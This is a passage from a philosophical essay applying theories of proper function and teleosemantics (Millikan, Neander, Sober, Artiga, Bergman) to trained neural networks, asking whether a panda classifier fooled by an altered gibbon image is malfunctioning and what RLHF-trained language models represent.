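Millikan's definition covers artefacts, but philosophers dispute whether it covers everything that learning produces. She counts trial-and-error learning as copying, because each rewarded act is a model for the next. Garson thinks this kind of learning is better described as keeping a disposition. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* describes the objection that Millikan's theory can't assign functions to new traits that no process selected for.

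Derived functions offer a way around the dispute over whether training is a kind of selection. Programmers have copied training procedures from project to project because those procedures produced networks that fitted their labels. If this history gives a procedure a function, each network the procedure produces has a derived function.

The two routes lead to different conclusions about a failed training run. Suppose a bug stops training after ten steps, and the network still labels pictures almost at random. Training has kept hardly anything because of its effects, so on Garson's theory the network has little or no function to fail at. But if its function derives from the training procedure, the network is supposed to fit its labels and is defective, like the malformed heart.

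### The leaking gas hose

The other premise, that whatever persists because of its effects has the function of producing them, is false as it stands. Butlin cites a counterexample from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which gas leaking from a hose poisons anyone who comes to repair it. The leak persists because it poisons people, but poisoning people is not its function.

Butlin's five elements don't clearly exclude the hose. The leak is a feature that can persist or change. The hose is in an environment, the repairer's arrival could count as an input, the gas is an output, and the repairer's collapse is feedback that lets the leak continue. The list describes what selection and learning have in common, but something else has to explain why they produce functions when the hose doesn't.

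The philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose account Butlin follows, holds that natural selection and learning from feedback both give functions. He groups them because both build complex systems in nature that reliably bring about results in varied circumstances, often by representing those circumstances. He doesn't look for a single formula that excludes all cases like the leak. The leak is different from these systems because no process has refined it or made it better at poisoning people.

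Butlin thinks the same reasoning applies to machine learning, which also produces complex adaptations that build on one another. He adds that every real form of learning itself has a function, because either natural selection or a designer produced it. This makes it more plausible that the products of learning have functions too.

Restricting premise 2 to selection and learning from feedback rules out the gas hose as a counterexample. But the argument then depends on whether gradient descent resembles animal learning in the ways that matter. The panda network recognises pandas it has never seen, in new poses and places, yet an invisible change to an image can make it fail. If learning is included because it produces reliable results, this counts somewhat against the network, but not decisively, because reliability comes in degrees and animals' learned responses also fail in unusual conditions.

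### Language models

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) use these ideas to ask whether a language model's internal states can be about the world or only about text. They suggest that learning alone, without selection, may provide the required history. Initial training gives a model the function of predicting the next word, which it fulfils whenever it predicts correctly, whether or not the resulting sentence is true.

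Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank the model's answers by standards that usually include truthfulness. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the language model the further function of producing true statements, so a false statement is a failure even if it is fluent. They add that the model can have this function without being accurate, just as prey animals can have the function of detecting predators even though they raise many false alarms.

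The argument about persistence doesn't support this conclusion by itself. The feedback comes from what people judged to be true, so we need a further argument to show that the function is truth and not approval. Goldstein and Levinstein draw a safer conclusion. They tie the function of a model's settings to their role in lowering the loss, and they think this role may include tracking the world, because knowing some physics helps a model predict the words in a physics textbook.

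In *Teleosemantics!*, the researcher Abram Demski proposes that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. A map and its territory carry the same amount of information about each other, but on this account the map is about the territory because the mapmaker adjusts the map to fit the land. Demski thinks an account like this could help us say when an AI system is honest. A model's statement means what it reports if training has optimised it to be accurate, but if training has optimised it only for its effect on listeners, the model is not communicating in this sense.

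### Swampman and the lucky network

The heart that formed by chance in a swamp, described earlier, is part of a larger thought experiment. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) presents the philosopher Donald Davidson's version, in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact duplicate of a living person. Philosophers call the duplicate Swampman. He walks and talks like anyone else, but if functions require a history, none of his organs has a function.

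Millikan accepts this. She compares such a heart to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. In the real world, nothing so intricately organised exists without the right history, so organisation is a reliable sign of function, just as turning litmus paper red is a sign that something is an acid but isn't what makes it one. Her reply works only if a theory of function should identify what actual functions have in common, as "water is H₂O" does for water. If the theory should instead capture everything people would call a function, Swampman remains a counterexample.

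Landau and Keren point out that a theory based only on evolution similarly has trouble with language models, because they didn't evolve. On Shea's theory, Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but they can acquire it as he learns from feedback. A trained network has already learned, so its lack of ancestors need not matter.

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski treats the matter as a choice between two senses of "optimised". Something can be optimised because an optimising process produced it, or because its structure is well explained by assuming that it serves a purpose. Swampman is optimised only in the structural sense. But if we adopt that sense, Demski thinks we would also have to say that drifting gas means something when it briefly spells out "1+1=2", as it will somewhere in the universe. He sees a reasonable case for either choice and calls his own discussion too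 loose for firm conclusions.

The nearest thing to Swampman in computing is an untrained network. It outputs labels, but its parameters are random, and no process has selected them for their effects. It is very unlikely to recognise pandas. If a network has a million parameters with 100 possible values each, the chance of randomly picking a particular combination is 1 in 10 to the power of 2,000,000. Many other combinations would also work, but far too few for random choice to be a practical way of finding one.

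Suppose someone generates random networks, tests each one and keeps the first that recognises pandas. This network differs from Swampman because it still exists as a result of passing the test, even though its parameters arose by chance. It can therefore have a function under a theory that accepts retention as a source of functions.

### Copies and networks with two histories

On Millikan's account, copies of a trained network keep the original's function. If a company puts the panda network on a million phones because it recognises pandas, each copy exists partly because the original recognised them. The copies no longer learn, but they don't need to, just as a heart doesn't need further natural selection to keep its function of pumping blood.

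Someone who had only the file couldn't tell a copy of the trained network from an identical file that arose by chance. According to *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023), critics of historical theories of mental content similarly complain that if content depends on an unknown history, we can't know what it is. This is a practical problem for commercial models when companies keep the training data secret. An unknown history makes a function harder to discover, but doesn't show that there isn't one.

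Researchers who study adversarial examples might also copy the panda network because it is easy to fool. Those copies would exist because earlier ones accepted altered gibbons, so on Millikan's definition being fooled could be one of their functions, alongside recognising pandas. This isn't absurd, since a laboratory may keep a strain of mice precisely because they get a certain disease. But it means two identical copies can have different functions if people made them for different reasons.

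A network trained on another network's answers has its own training history. Training kept its settings because they made its answers match the older network's, whatever the older network was for. Butlin holds that such differences in history matter even when the behaviour is the same. On his view, a network trained to copy every move of a reward-trained game player would not be an agent, although the original player is.

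Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on new examples, gives the network a second training history. Suppose a hospital takes a network that recognises animals and fine-tunes it to find fractures in X-rays. The parts that detect edges may hardly change. Training first kept them because they helped to tell pandas from gibbons, and later because they helped to find fractures.

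On the traditional selected-effects theory, as Garson states it, a trait's function depends on recent selection. A penguin's flippers descend from wings, but they are now for swimming because recent selection has favoured swimming. By this standard, the edge detectors are now for finding fractures. It is less clear whether a part that detects black and white fur still has a function if the hospital has no use for it and fine-tuning never touched it. In an animal, mutations tend to degrade a trait that selection no longer maintains, but an unused part of a network can stay intact indefinitely. The part has lost its function if only recent selection counts, but it is still for recognising fur if any past selection counts.

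In a language model, the histories can conflict. Many people repeat the myth that humans use only 10% of their brains, so a model may learn to continue a sentence with it. After further training on human ratings of truthfulness, the model may still repeat the myth when asked. It has then made a reasonable prediction of what people write but has failed to tell the truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid the conflict by treating next-word prediction as a means of serving the model's other functions. This works when the likely sentence is also true. When it isn't, we need to say which function takes priority. The one from the later training is the better candidate because that training changed the model's answers where the two conflicted.

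### Could a function depend only on the present?

The simplest way to give Swampman functions is to stop requiring that functions depend on history. Cummins's causal-role account does this, but, as described earlier, it can't explain malfunction. Hundertmark discusses two theories that try to give Swampman functions and still explain malfunction.

According to Bence Nanay, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, which includes the reproduction of its relatives. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, because pumping would help. According to Timothy Schroeder, a thing has the function of doing something if a regulating system steers it towards doing that. The regulating system must register whether the goal has been reached and feed this information back to reduce any remaining difference, as the body does with its temperature.

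Nanay's theory doesn't apply directly to a network, because a network has no fitness. Schroeder's applies well during training, when the program measures the loss, feeds it back and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. But this regulation ends when training does. On his theory, a network running on a phone would then have no function unless something continued to correct it, such as a company that retrained it whenever its errors increased. On a historical theory, the network keeps its function after training stops.

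Hundertmark's own objection is to theories that explain mental content through functions of this kind. These theories require parts of the brain to have certain dispositions, such as a disposition to correct a visual state that doesn't match the scene. If those dispositions depend on the actual body and surroundings, they are too easy to lose. A blindfolded person's visual system can't correct its states against the scene, but the person can still have visual experiences with content.

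The theories could instead refer to what would happen under standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because the standard conditions for dissolving don't include the film. But we would then have to say what the standard conditions are for a visual system. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible answer is a body and surroundings in which everything works as designed. On Hundertmark's view, "design" in living things refers to past selection, so the theories would depend on history after all.

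Millikan used a similar argument in 1989. A mouse is disposed to run from a cat, but not under water or without oxygen. If normal conditions were the average conditions for mice, throwing all the other mice into outer space would change what counts as normal for the one left behind. She concluded that normal conditions must be something like those in which mice's dispositions actually helped them survive.

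Defenders of present-day theories can accept that content is gained and lost as circumstances change, or look for standard conditions that don't depend on history. Hundertmark thinks a third reply is the most promising: base functions on what a type of thing does, not on what each individual can do. A stopped heart would then have the function of pumping because hearts pump. But this requires a way to sort things into types without using their history, and it may not help with the Swampman case.

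Sorting healthy copies from malfunctioning ones is easier for networks, because every copy of a file has the same parameters. If one copy runs on a faulty chip and labels everything a panda, it differs from the rest, so we can say it malfunctions. But every healthy copy labels the altered gibbon a panda, so comparing copies can't show that this response is an error.

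## Does the function that training gives include the imitations?

Suppose training did give the panda network a function. That function could be to pick out pandas, in which case the network fails when it accepts the altered gibbon. It could also be to pick out a pattern that appeared with pandas in the training pictures, and the altered gibbon may have that pattern. The training history seems to fit both descriptions. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem and usually illustrate it with a frog.

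### The frog and the pellet

Leopard frogs shoot out their tongues at small, dark things that move across their field of view. These things are often flies, so the frog gets a meal, but it will also snap at a pellet from an air gun. Some signal in its brain links what it sees to the movement of its tongue. One can describe this signal as being for detecting flies, food, or anything small, dark, and moving. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake under the first two descriptions, but not under the third.

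The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle which description is right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he assumed for simplicity that in the frog's habitat all flies were small, dark, moving things and vice versa, which makes the two properties coextensive. Any frog that snapped at flies then also snapped at small, dark, moving things, and it got the same meals. Fodor concluded that if we are free to choose either description, the signal's function can't determine what the signal is about.

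The problem doesn't depend on a perfect overlap. Martínez shows this in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* with an imaginary creature called Democritus. A mechanism in Democritus's brain switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby, and he then grabs and eats it. Most of these things are peaches, which are good for him.

Suppose Democritus meets 100 orange, round things, 90 of them peaches. Each peach adds 1 to his fitness, and each of the other ten things subtracts 1. If the mechanism is a detector of orange, round things, it has made 100 correct detections worth 0.8 on average, for a total of 80. If it is a detector of peaches, it has made 90 correct detections, each adding 1, and ten false alarms, each subtracting 1, again for a total of 80. The second description counts ten of the meals as errors, but Democritus has eaten the same things either way. Martínez derives the general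 result that the mechanism contributes equally to fitness under either description.

Knowing what information a signal carries doesn't help us decide what it represents either. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one. The cell carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, and a small piece of texture. If a cell represents whatever it carries information about, this one represents all three.

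### Selection of and selection for

The standard reply to Fodor uses the distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" that the philosopher Elliott Sober drew in 1984. He illustrated it with a toy that contains balls of several sizes and a series of discs with holes in them. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. All the smallest balls happen to be green, so there is selection of green balls. But there is selection for smallness, because the balls get through because they are small and would do so in any colour.

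A trait is thus selected for a property only if that property helped to cause the selection. This means a trait can be selected for one property and not for another that always occurs with it. Hearts, for example, are for pumping and not for thumping.

Fodor later objected that selection can't distinguish properties that always occur together, such as having a heart and having a kidney, if we assume that every creature with one has the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that hearts and kidneys have different effects, so they can play different parts in a history of selection. If two properties had all the same effects, they would arguably be the same property.

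But Sober's distinction doesn't settle the case of the frog. The prey's being small, dark and moving caused the signal, and its being nutritious caused the benefit. Neither was a by-product like the thumping, because frogs got fed by snapping at small, dark, moving things. The same problem arises wherever one effect leads to another. Suppose a gene changes an antelope's haemoglobin so that it takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then climb to higher ground, where richer pasture keeps it healthier. All of these effects helped cause the gene's spread, so there was selection for all of them.

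The distinction does rule out some descriptions. No frog ever survived because it swallowed a pellet, so the signal isn't for detecting "flies or pellets". Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* treats such descriptions as instances of the "grue" puzzle, which is a problem for everyone who generalises from past cases, not just for theories of function. But excluding "flies or pellets" doesn't make snapping at a pellet an error, because the signal could still be for detecting small, dark, moving things, and a pellet is one.

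With a network, we can test directly whether a property helped to cause the selection. Suppose every photograph of a panda has a speck of dust in one corner. If we erase the specks and the loss stays the same, the network isn't using them, and training selected its settings for something else. If we remove the faint checkerboard from the earlier example and the loss rises, the checkerboard was one of the causes. Non-robust features would pass this test, since they help networks label ordinary photographs correctly. So they would count among the causes of selection, like the fly's small, dark, moving appearance and unlike the thumping of the heart.

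### A thousand pictures

Suppose the training set contains 500 pictures of pandas, all with a certain fine texture, and 500 pictures of other things, none with it. At least three rules label every picture correctly: accept pandas, accept anything with the texture, and accept anything that is a panda or has the texture. No measurement on these 1,000 pictures can show which of these rules a network follows.

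The makers now add 100 pictures that have the texture but don't show pandas, all with the label "not a panda". These are the errors that each rule makes:

| Rule for accepting a picture | Errors in the first 1,000 | Errors in all 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| It shows a panda | 0 | 0 |
| It has the texture | 0 | 100 |
| It shows a panda or has the texture | 0 | 100 |
| It shows a panda or has a purple triangle in the corner | 0 | 0 |

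The texture rule is now wrong about 9% of the pictures. If the network relies on the texture, the new pictures raise its loss, and training on them weakens its response to the texture. So the larger training set changes what training selects for, as well as giving us better evidence about what the network does.

The last rule in the table shows the limits of this remedy. None of the 1,100 pictures has a purple triangle, so none counts against accepting gibbons with purple triangles. The makers could add pictures with purple triangles, but there will always be other marks. Even if a mark is only one pixel of a particular colour in a particular place, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels allows more than 800 billion marks. A million such pictures could contain at most about 50 billion of them.

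Still, the triangle is a weaker candidate for the network's function than the texture was. The texture was in the first 500 panda pictures and could help lower the loss. The triangle appeared in no picture, so accepting it never helped, just as swallowing pellets never helped a frog. If the network accepts a gibbon with a triangle, this is a side effect of settings that training kept for other reasons.

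The more serious problem returns if all the panda pictures share some other feature that the 600 other pictures lack, such as the green of the bamboo in the background. A network could use this green to get every label right. The makers can add pictures of bamboo without pandas, but only if they realize that the network might rely on the bamboo.

### Adversarial training as further selection

Adversarial training automates the search for such pictures. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, mentioned earlier, writes its aim as one problem inside another:

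minimise over θ: E[ max J(θ, x + δ, y) ], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The symbols are the same as before, with E as the average over the training set. The maximum is over the permitted changes. In practice, training repeats these steps:

1. Take a training picture, such as a gibbon, and hold the parameters fixed.
2. Use projected gradient descent to find a small change that makes the loss for "gibbon" as high as possible.
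3. Keep the label "gibbon" for the changed picture.
4. Hold the changed picture fixed, and adjust the parameters to lower the loss on it.

If the network uses a checkerboard pattern to recognise pandas, step 2 may well add that pattern to the gibbon, and step 4 then weakens the network's response to the checkerboard. This has the same effect as the 100 textured pictures, except that the program makes new examples at every step and chooses the ones that the current network handles worst.

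On the selected-effects view, adversarial training changes the network's function because it penalises responding to the checkerboard, which ordinary training favours. So even if two networks share the same photographs, labels and makers, the same altered gibbon image may fall within one network's function but outside the other's.

Adversarial training selects against only some mimics. It searches for the change that most reduces the network's confidence in the correct label, so an altered picture of a gibbon may imitate a panda, a lemur or anything else. The bound ε on the size of the change excludes garish patches, and fooling images are left out because they don't start from a training picture. Training therefore doesn't penalise the network for accepting either of these.

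Some imitations within the bound still fool even robust networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard described earlier misclassifies about a quarter of attacked pictures. These are failures by the standard of the network's own training, because training repeatedly penalized errors of this kind but didn't eliminate them.

Step 3 also assumes that a change within the bound never alters the correct label. So this training favours giving the same answer to every picture close to a training photograph. That usually helps to pick out pandas, but it isn't the same as picking them out.

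### What the user needed, or what the detector responds to

More training can change a network's function, but it can't remove every alternative description. Philosophers have therefore looked for a principle to determine which part of the history matters.

Millikan bases a signal's meaning on how its use helped in the past. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers use this signal by diving. Many splashes may be false alarms, but diving helped past beavers only when there was danger, so for Millikan the splash means danger. She calls the circumstances that explain such past successes Normal conditions. In the frog, the user of the signal is the system that moves the tongue. This system helped past frogs only when it caught something nutritious, so the signal means "food here", and a frog that snaps at a pellet is in error even if nothing in its brain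 is broken.

For the panda network, the answer depends on how its label has been used. Suppose a wildlife charity runs the network on pictures from forest cameras and sends a ranger wherever it reports a panda. The rangers find pandas, so the charity copies the network onto more cameras. The presence of pandas explains this success, and the texture matters only because it led the rangers to them. The altered gibbon is then outside the network's function. During training, however, the label was used only to compute the loss, and success required only that it match the label on file.

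A common objection is that Millikan's principle makes signals mean too much. The frog benefited only from food that wasn't infected, and only when no crow was about to eat the frog. *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman, 2021) quotes a similar example from Neander about male hoverflies chasing females. Only fertile females that lived long enough to lay eggs contributed to the males' success, so a male would be in error whenever he chased an infertile one. Likewise, the charity's network would be in error if it correctly recognised a panda that wandered off before the ranger came.

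Millikan replies that a signal can't mean something so specific unless its producer can detect it, and the frog's eyes don't detect infections. Martínez argues that producers generally can detect such things in the relevant sense. If detecting something only means responding in a way that makes its presence more likely, then a picture of a panda also makes it more likely that a panda is there and will stay.

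Neander looks instead at what causes the signal. In her view, a sensory signal represents whatever the system was selected for responding to. A frog's eyes respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so natural selection can't have favoured frogs for responding to nutritional value. The signal therefore represents "something small, dark and moving", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. Frogs can still make mistakes, as when a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand.

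On this account, if training kept the panda network's settings because they responded to the texture, then the network performs its function when it accepts an altered picture of a gibbon that has the texture. The network would also be correct to reject a picture of a real panda if someone had removed the texture.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu illustrates the disagreement. The kimu are imaginary creatures, all colour-blind until a mutation makes some of them respond to red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to look for something red. The climb keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's brain state means that there are no snorf around, and she accepts this. Pietroski finds it implausible because the kimu would happily join a crowd of snorf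 if someone planted a red flag there. On Neander's theory, the state means "red". An altered gibbon plays the same role for the network as the planted flag does for the kimu.

Neander's main difficulty is deciding which cause of the frog's signal the signal represents. It responds to the light that reaches the frog's eyes as well as to the object, and it would be odd to say that the frog detects light patterns instead of objects. She therefore adds the condition that if a system was selected for responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, the signal represents the object. Critics, including Artiga, doubt that this condition is consistent with her basic idea.

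If training favoured responding to a pixel pattern as a means of responding to the texture of real fur, then the system's response to the altered gibbon is an error even on Neander's view, because no such fur was in front of the camera. But it isn't clear that training did this. The loss depends only on the picture file and the label, so responding to the pixels lowered the loss whatever had produced them.

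### What explains the other properties

Artiga distinguishes two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is which cause in the chain a signal represents, for instance the light or the insect. He thinks Millikan answers this by looking at the signal's user, since light patterns don't provide food. The second is which property of the insect the signal represents, and he thinks her theory leaves too many candidates.

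Artiga's example is the dragonfly, which has a set of nerve cells that fire when a small target moves across its view in a certain direction. In one study, dragonflies caught their prey 95% of the time. If we pretend that they eat only mosquitoes, the prey is small, black, nutritious and a mosquito, and all of these properties help to explain why the hunting succeeded. Artiga proposes that the cells' signal represents the property that best explains why the others occur together. Being a mosquito explains why the prey is small, black and nutritious, whereas being black doesn't explain why it is nutritious, so on his account the cells represent mosquitoes.

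We can compare explanations by counting how many of the other properties each one explains. Suppose the charity's rangers succeeded because of things that were pandas and had black eye patches, thick fur and the fine texture. Being a panda explains the other three properties, while the texture explains none of them. The "panda" label is then for pandas, and accepting the altered gibbon is an error. This holds even if the network detects only the texture, as long as pandas are the reason the texture was worth detecting.

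The answer is less reassuring when something other than the animal connects the properties. Suppose all 500 panda photographs came from one camera at one zoo. That shared source explains the faint pattern left by the camera's sensor, the green of the bamboo and the presence of a panda, and therefore the eye patches. Being a panda explains the eye patches but not the sensor pattern. If the network used all of these properties to match its labels, the best explanation may be the camera, and the network's function would be to recognise that camera's photographs. That might be the right conclusion about such a network, even though its makers would have wanted it to recognise pandas.

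Some classes have no unifying property. A network at an airport might learn the label "not allowed in hand luggage" from pictures of scissors, lighters and large bottles of water. Nothing about these objects explains why their visible features occur together. Artiga says that when no smaller set of properties explains the rest, the signal represents the whole set. On this view, nothing separates the class from the features that went with it.

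### Can we accept more than one answer?

Bergman argues that the frog's signal has several contents, each useful for explaining something different. The frog responds to small, dark, moving things in order to catch flies, and catches flies in order to get food. Each description picks out a real part of the explanation of why the signal exists. Food explains why snapping makes sense, and the visible features explain what sets it off. Philosophers disagree about which description gives "the" content and about what a good theory should say about the frog. Bergman argues that the best explanation of this stubborn disagreement is that there is no single right answer.

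This indeterminacy would be disastrous if any description were acceptable, but the range is limited. The frog's signal isn't about pellets as such, or about distant helicopters. Bergman compares this to vague words such as "bald", which have no exact boundary but are still wrong for a man with a full head of hair. If a frog could talk, another frog could act on its word even if the word left open whether it meant a fly or merely something small, dark and moving. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) later concludes that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon, but he still holds that we should judge a theory that assigns several contents by the same standards as any other, such as whether it allows for error and makes sense of behaviour.

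Artiga objects that scientists and ordinary people don't treat such states as having many contents, even when they disagree about which content is right. If the dragonfly's signal is indeterminate, many states in human brains probably are too.

"Panda" and "has the texture" classify all of the first 1,000 pictures the same way, but they differ on the altered gibbon. The classifier's acceptance of that picture is an error if its label means "panda" and correct if it means "has the texture". On Bergman's view, both verdicts are true of the same response. This is harmless when sorting holiday photographs, but it means the training history alone doesn't settle whether accepting this mimic was an error. Bergman's view may still be the most accurate account of an ordinary network whose training pictures never separated pandas from the texture. Artiga's principle and Millikan's both give a definite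 answer, but they get it from how pandas cause the texture or from how people used the label, and the network's training was the same either way.

### Pandas or the labels that people gave them

Another candidate is that training selected for agreement with human labels. The loss J(θ, x, y) depends on the picture and its label, not on whether the picture actually shows a panda. Suppose that among the 500 pictures of other things, the labellers mistook ten badgers for pandas. Scored against these labels, a network that accepts only pandas makes ten errors in 1,000, and a network that also accepts those badgers makes none. Correcting the labels would change the loss, but learning that one animal was a person in a panda costume would not, as long as the file and its label stayed the same. By Sober's test, agreement with the labels is a cause of what training keeps.

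A frog's history differs from a network's training because labels played no part in it. A frog that swallowed a pellet went hungry, whereas a network that accepts a badger mislabelled as the intended class lowers its loss.

The labels were mostly correct because the labellers looked at pictures of pandas, so pandas also helped to cause the selection, one step further back. How much the difference between the labels and actual pandas matters depends on the labellers' mistakes. If the mistakes are random, no visible pattern predicts them, and the best general way to match the labels is still to recognise pandas. The network can match the wrong labels only by memorising particular pictures. If the labellers call every badger a panda, the network will learn to do so too, and its response to a new badger will fit its training but not what its makers wanted.

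Classifying the altered gibbon as a panda is an error if the system's function is to detect pandas. It is also an error if the function is to predict what people would call the picture, because they would call it a gibbon. But the training set contains only the labels people actually gave, and those fit "people would call it a panda" and "has the texture" equally well. Defining the function in terms of labels instead of pandas therefore still leaves it indeterminate.

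In the next-class experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, the only training pictures labelled "cat" showed birds with a small perturbation, yet the new network often recognised real cats. Its "cat" response was shaped by the hidden pattern in those pictures and by whatever it learned about how birds look, and no real cat contributed directly. If this response has a function, detecting the pattern is a better candidate than detecting cats. Like the altered gibbon, a real cat is then unlike any picture the network saw with that label, and the network accepts it because of a shared pattern.

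*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, applies theories of this kind to language models. According to the paper, the internal features of a model that has only learned to predict text represent which words occur together. Further training on people's judgements redirects these features towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and ratings, rather than towards the world itself. The paper adds that a model may still be competent about the world without representing it, at least where understanding is concerned.

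Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly argues that a language model gets its connection to the world from the people who rate its answers. He says these theories became credible as accounts of animals that had to feed and flee, and are less convincing when success means producing adequate language. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) points out that the people who supply texts and ratings can easily distort what a model learns about the world.

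Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to the charge of borrowing by pointing out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still refer to it, because their words connect to it through a chain of other people. They think a language model is one more link in such a chain.

The uranium example shows that an indirect connection can be enough for words to be about something, but it doesn't remove the earlier worry that raters reward what they believe, whether or not it is true. As with the badgers, the case for truth is strong where mistakes are rare and unsystematic, but weak where most raters share the same false belief.

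### Do learned features and quirks deserve different verdicts?

The gibbon with the texture is a disputed case because the texture helped to lower the loss. An adversarial bug instead exploits a quirk that is a by-product of settings training kept for other reasons. None of the answers above includes a gibbon that relies on such a quirk in the network's function. Neander's theory excludes it because training never favoured that response, and Bergman's range of acceptable descriptions excludes it for the same reason it excludes "flies or pellets".

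This matters less in practice than one might expect. Crawford and colleagues found that standard attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network rarely rely on quirks unless the permitted changes are tiny, so most of the mimics these attacks produce are the disputed ones.

Nakkiran's network for telling black pictures from white ones is a difficult case for this distinction. It became fragile when it memorised wrong labels. The settings that fitted those labels lowered the training loss, so training selected them for giving the wrong answer to the mislabelled pictures. The network also gives the wrong answer to slightly altered versions of other pictures, but training didn't select the settings for those errors, which are a side effect of the memorising.

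Interference between overlapping features is a harder case. In the earlier example, an attacker raised 50 unrelated features to produce a false reading for "panda". Training favoured the network's response to each of these features, and it may have favoured packing them together, because this let the network use more features. But the false reading was a side effect of this packing and did not help lower the loss. The function therefore does not include a gibbon image altered to exploit the interference, even though the perturbation consists entirely of useful features.

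Such a mimic may also fool other networks, because separately trained networks can arrange their features in the same way. Fooling several networks therefore doesn't show that a mimic falls within their function. Removing the pattern from real photographs of pandas and training again is a better test. If the label is then harder to learn, the pattern was useful in training, and Neander and Millikan can disagree about the gibbon that has it.

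## Can the intentions of designers and users settle what a system is for?

The makers of the panda network wanted a panda detector, not a texture detector, even if both would have fit their training pictures equally well. If a system's function is whatever the people behind it want it to do, then labelling the altered gibbon "panda" is outside the network's function, and we don't need to work out what training selected for. The same is true of the fooling images, stickers and football that the network labels "panda".

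If the intentions of designers and users settle what a system is for, we can answer the question quickly, without examining how the network works. The answer would be the same whether the network relied on eye patches, texture or a speck of dust. But we would need to know whose intentions count and how much they cover, and those intentions may not settle what the parts inside the network are for.

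### Functions that come from people

On the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an artefact is an object that someone made intentionally to accomplish some purpose. A stone from a river isn't an artefact, even if it makes a good hammer. A trained network is an artefact, although its makers left most of its details to the training procedure.

Theories that derive an artefact's function from intentions typically identify it with the capacities or purposes for which people "make or select" the artefact, as *Technological Artifacts in Philosophy* puts it. The word "select" matters because a charity that chooses a ready-made network for its forest cameras has a purpose for the network even though it didn't make it.

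Some philosophers give the original makers more authority. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, describes the view that an artefact is whatever its authors intended it to be, where "author" covers anyone responsible for creating it, including designers, inventors and builders. For the panda network, this could include the programmers, the company that paid them and perhaps the people who labelled the photographs. They needn't share an intention, since a labeller paid by the picture may only want to finish the batch.

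Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, defends a version that also requires success. On his view, something is an artefact of a certain kind only if someone intended to make a thing of that kind and succeeded. If a bug stops training after ten steps, the result is not a panda detector, even a bad one. Millikan, by contrast, still counts a can opener that can't open cans as a can opener. Success can also be partial. A network may label 95% of ordinary photographs correctly and fail on every altered one. Whether its makers have succeeded depends on whether they wanted to sort holiday pictures or to keep out people who would try to fool it.

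Intentions also depend on beliefs. Someone who intends a lever to open a tin must believe that it might, and someone who has never noticed the lever can't intend anything for it. This isn't a problem for the network as a whole, since its makers believed that training would produce something that recognises pandas, but it will matter for the network's parts.

Some writers doubt that intentions fix functions. Preston, in *The Case of the Recalcitrant Prototype*, grants that there would probably be no artefacts without human designers, makers and users in general, but notes that it is hard to show that any particular person's intentions are required. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, calls the usual view that function depends on the maker's intentions "fatally flawed".

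Hurshman (2023), in *Artifacts and intervention*, offers a rival theory, in which an artefact's functions are the effects that help its kind to persist. Suppose apps that name animals stay popular because their mistakes are funny. Amusing people with wrong labels would then be part of what these apps are for, whatever their makers intended. Hurshman wants a theory of function to guide people who use a technology or try to change its unwanted effects. Someone who wanted accurate labels would learn from this theory that correcting one app may achieve little while funny mistakes keep the others popular.

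The persistence theory and the intention theory assign the same purpose to a network that a charity keeps because it finds pandas, but different purposes to a system that survives for reasons its makers didn't intend.

### What did the makers ask for?

People can get exactly what they asked for without getting what they wanted. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) borrow terms from Ortega and Maini to distinguish the ideal specification, which is what the designer intended, from the design specification, which is what the designer implemented. They use "specification" broadly. For a system that learns from rewards, it includes the training environment, the rule that calculates the rewards and the learning algorithm.

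The ideal specification for the panda network is to accept pictures of pandas and reject everything else. The design specification consists of the labelled photographs, the loss, the network's layout and the training procedure. When the makers add 100 pictures that have the texture but no panda, they change the design specification to bring it closer to the ideal one, which stays the same. Adversarial training is another such change.

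Kenton and colleagues call the gap misspecification and treat it as the designer's mistake. Suppose an architect forgets to draw a back door and the builder follows the drawing. The house isn't what the architect wanted, but the builder did nothing wrong. Similarly, the altered gibbon shows that the network falls short of the ideal specification, but the fault may lie with the people who chose the pictures. A network can also fall short of its design specification, for example when adversarial training fails to remove the kind of error it penalises.

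The makers intended both to run this procedure on these pictures and to get a panda detector, so we still have to decide which intention determines the network's function.

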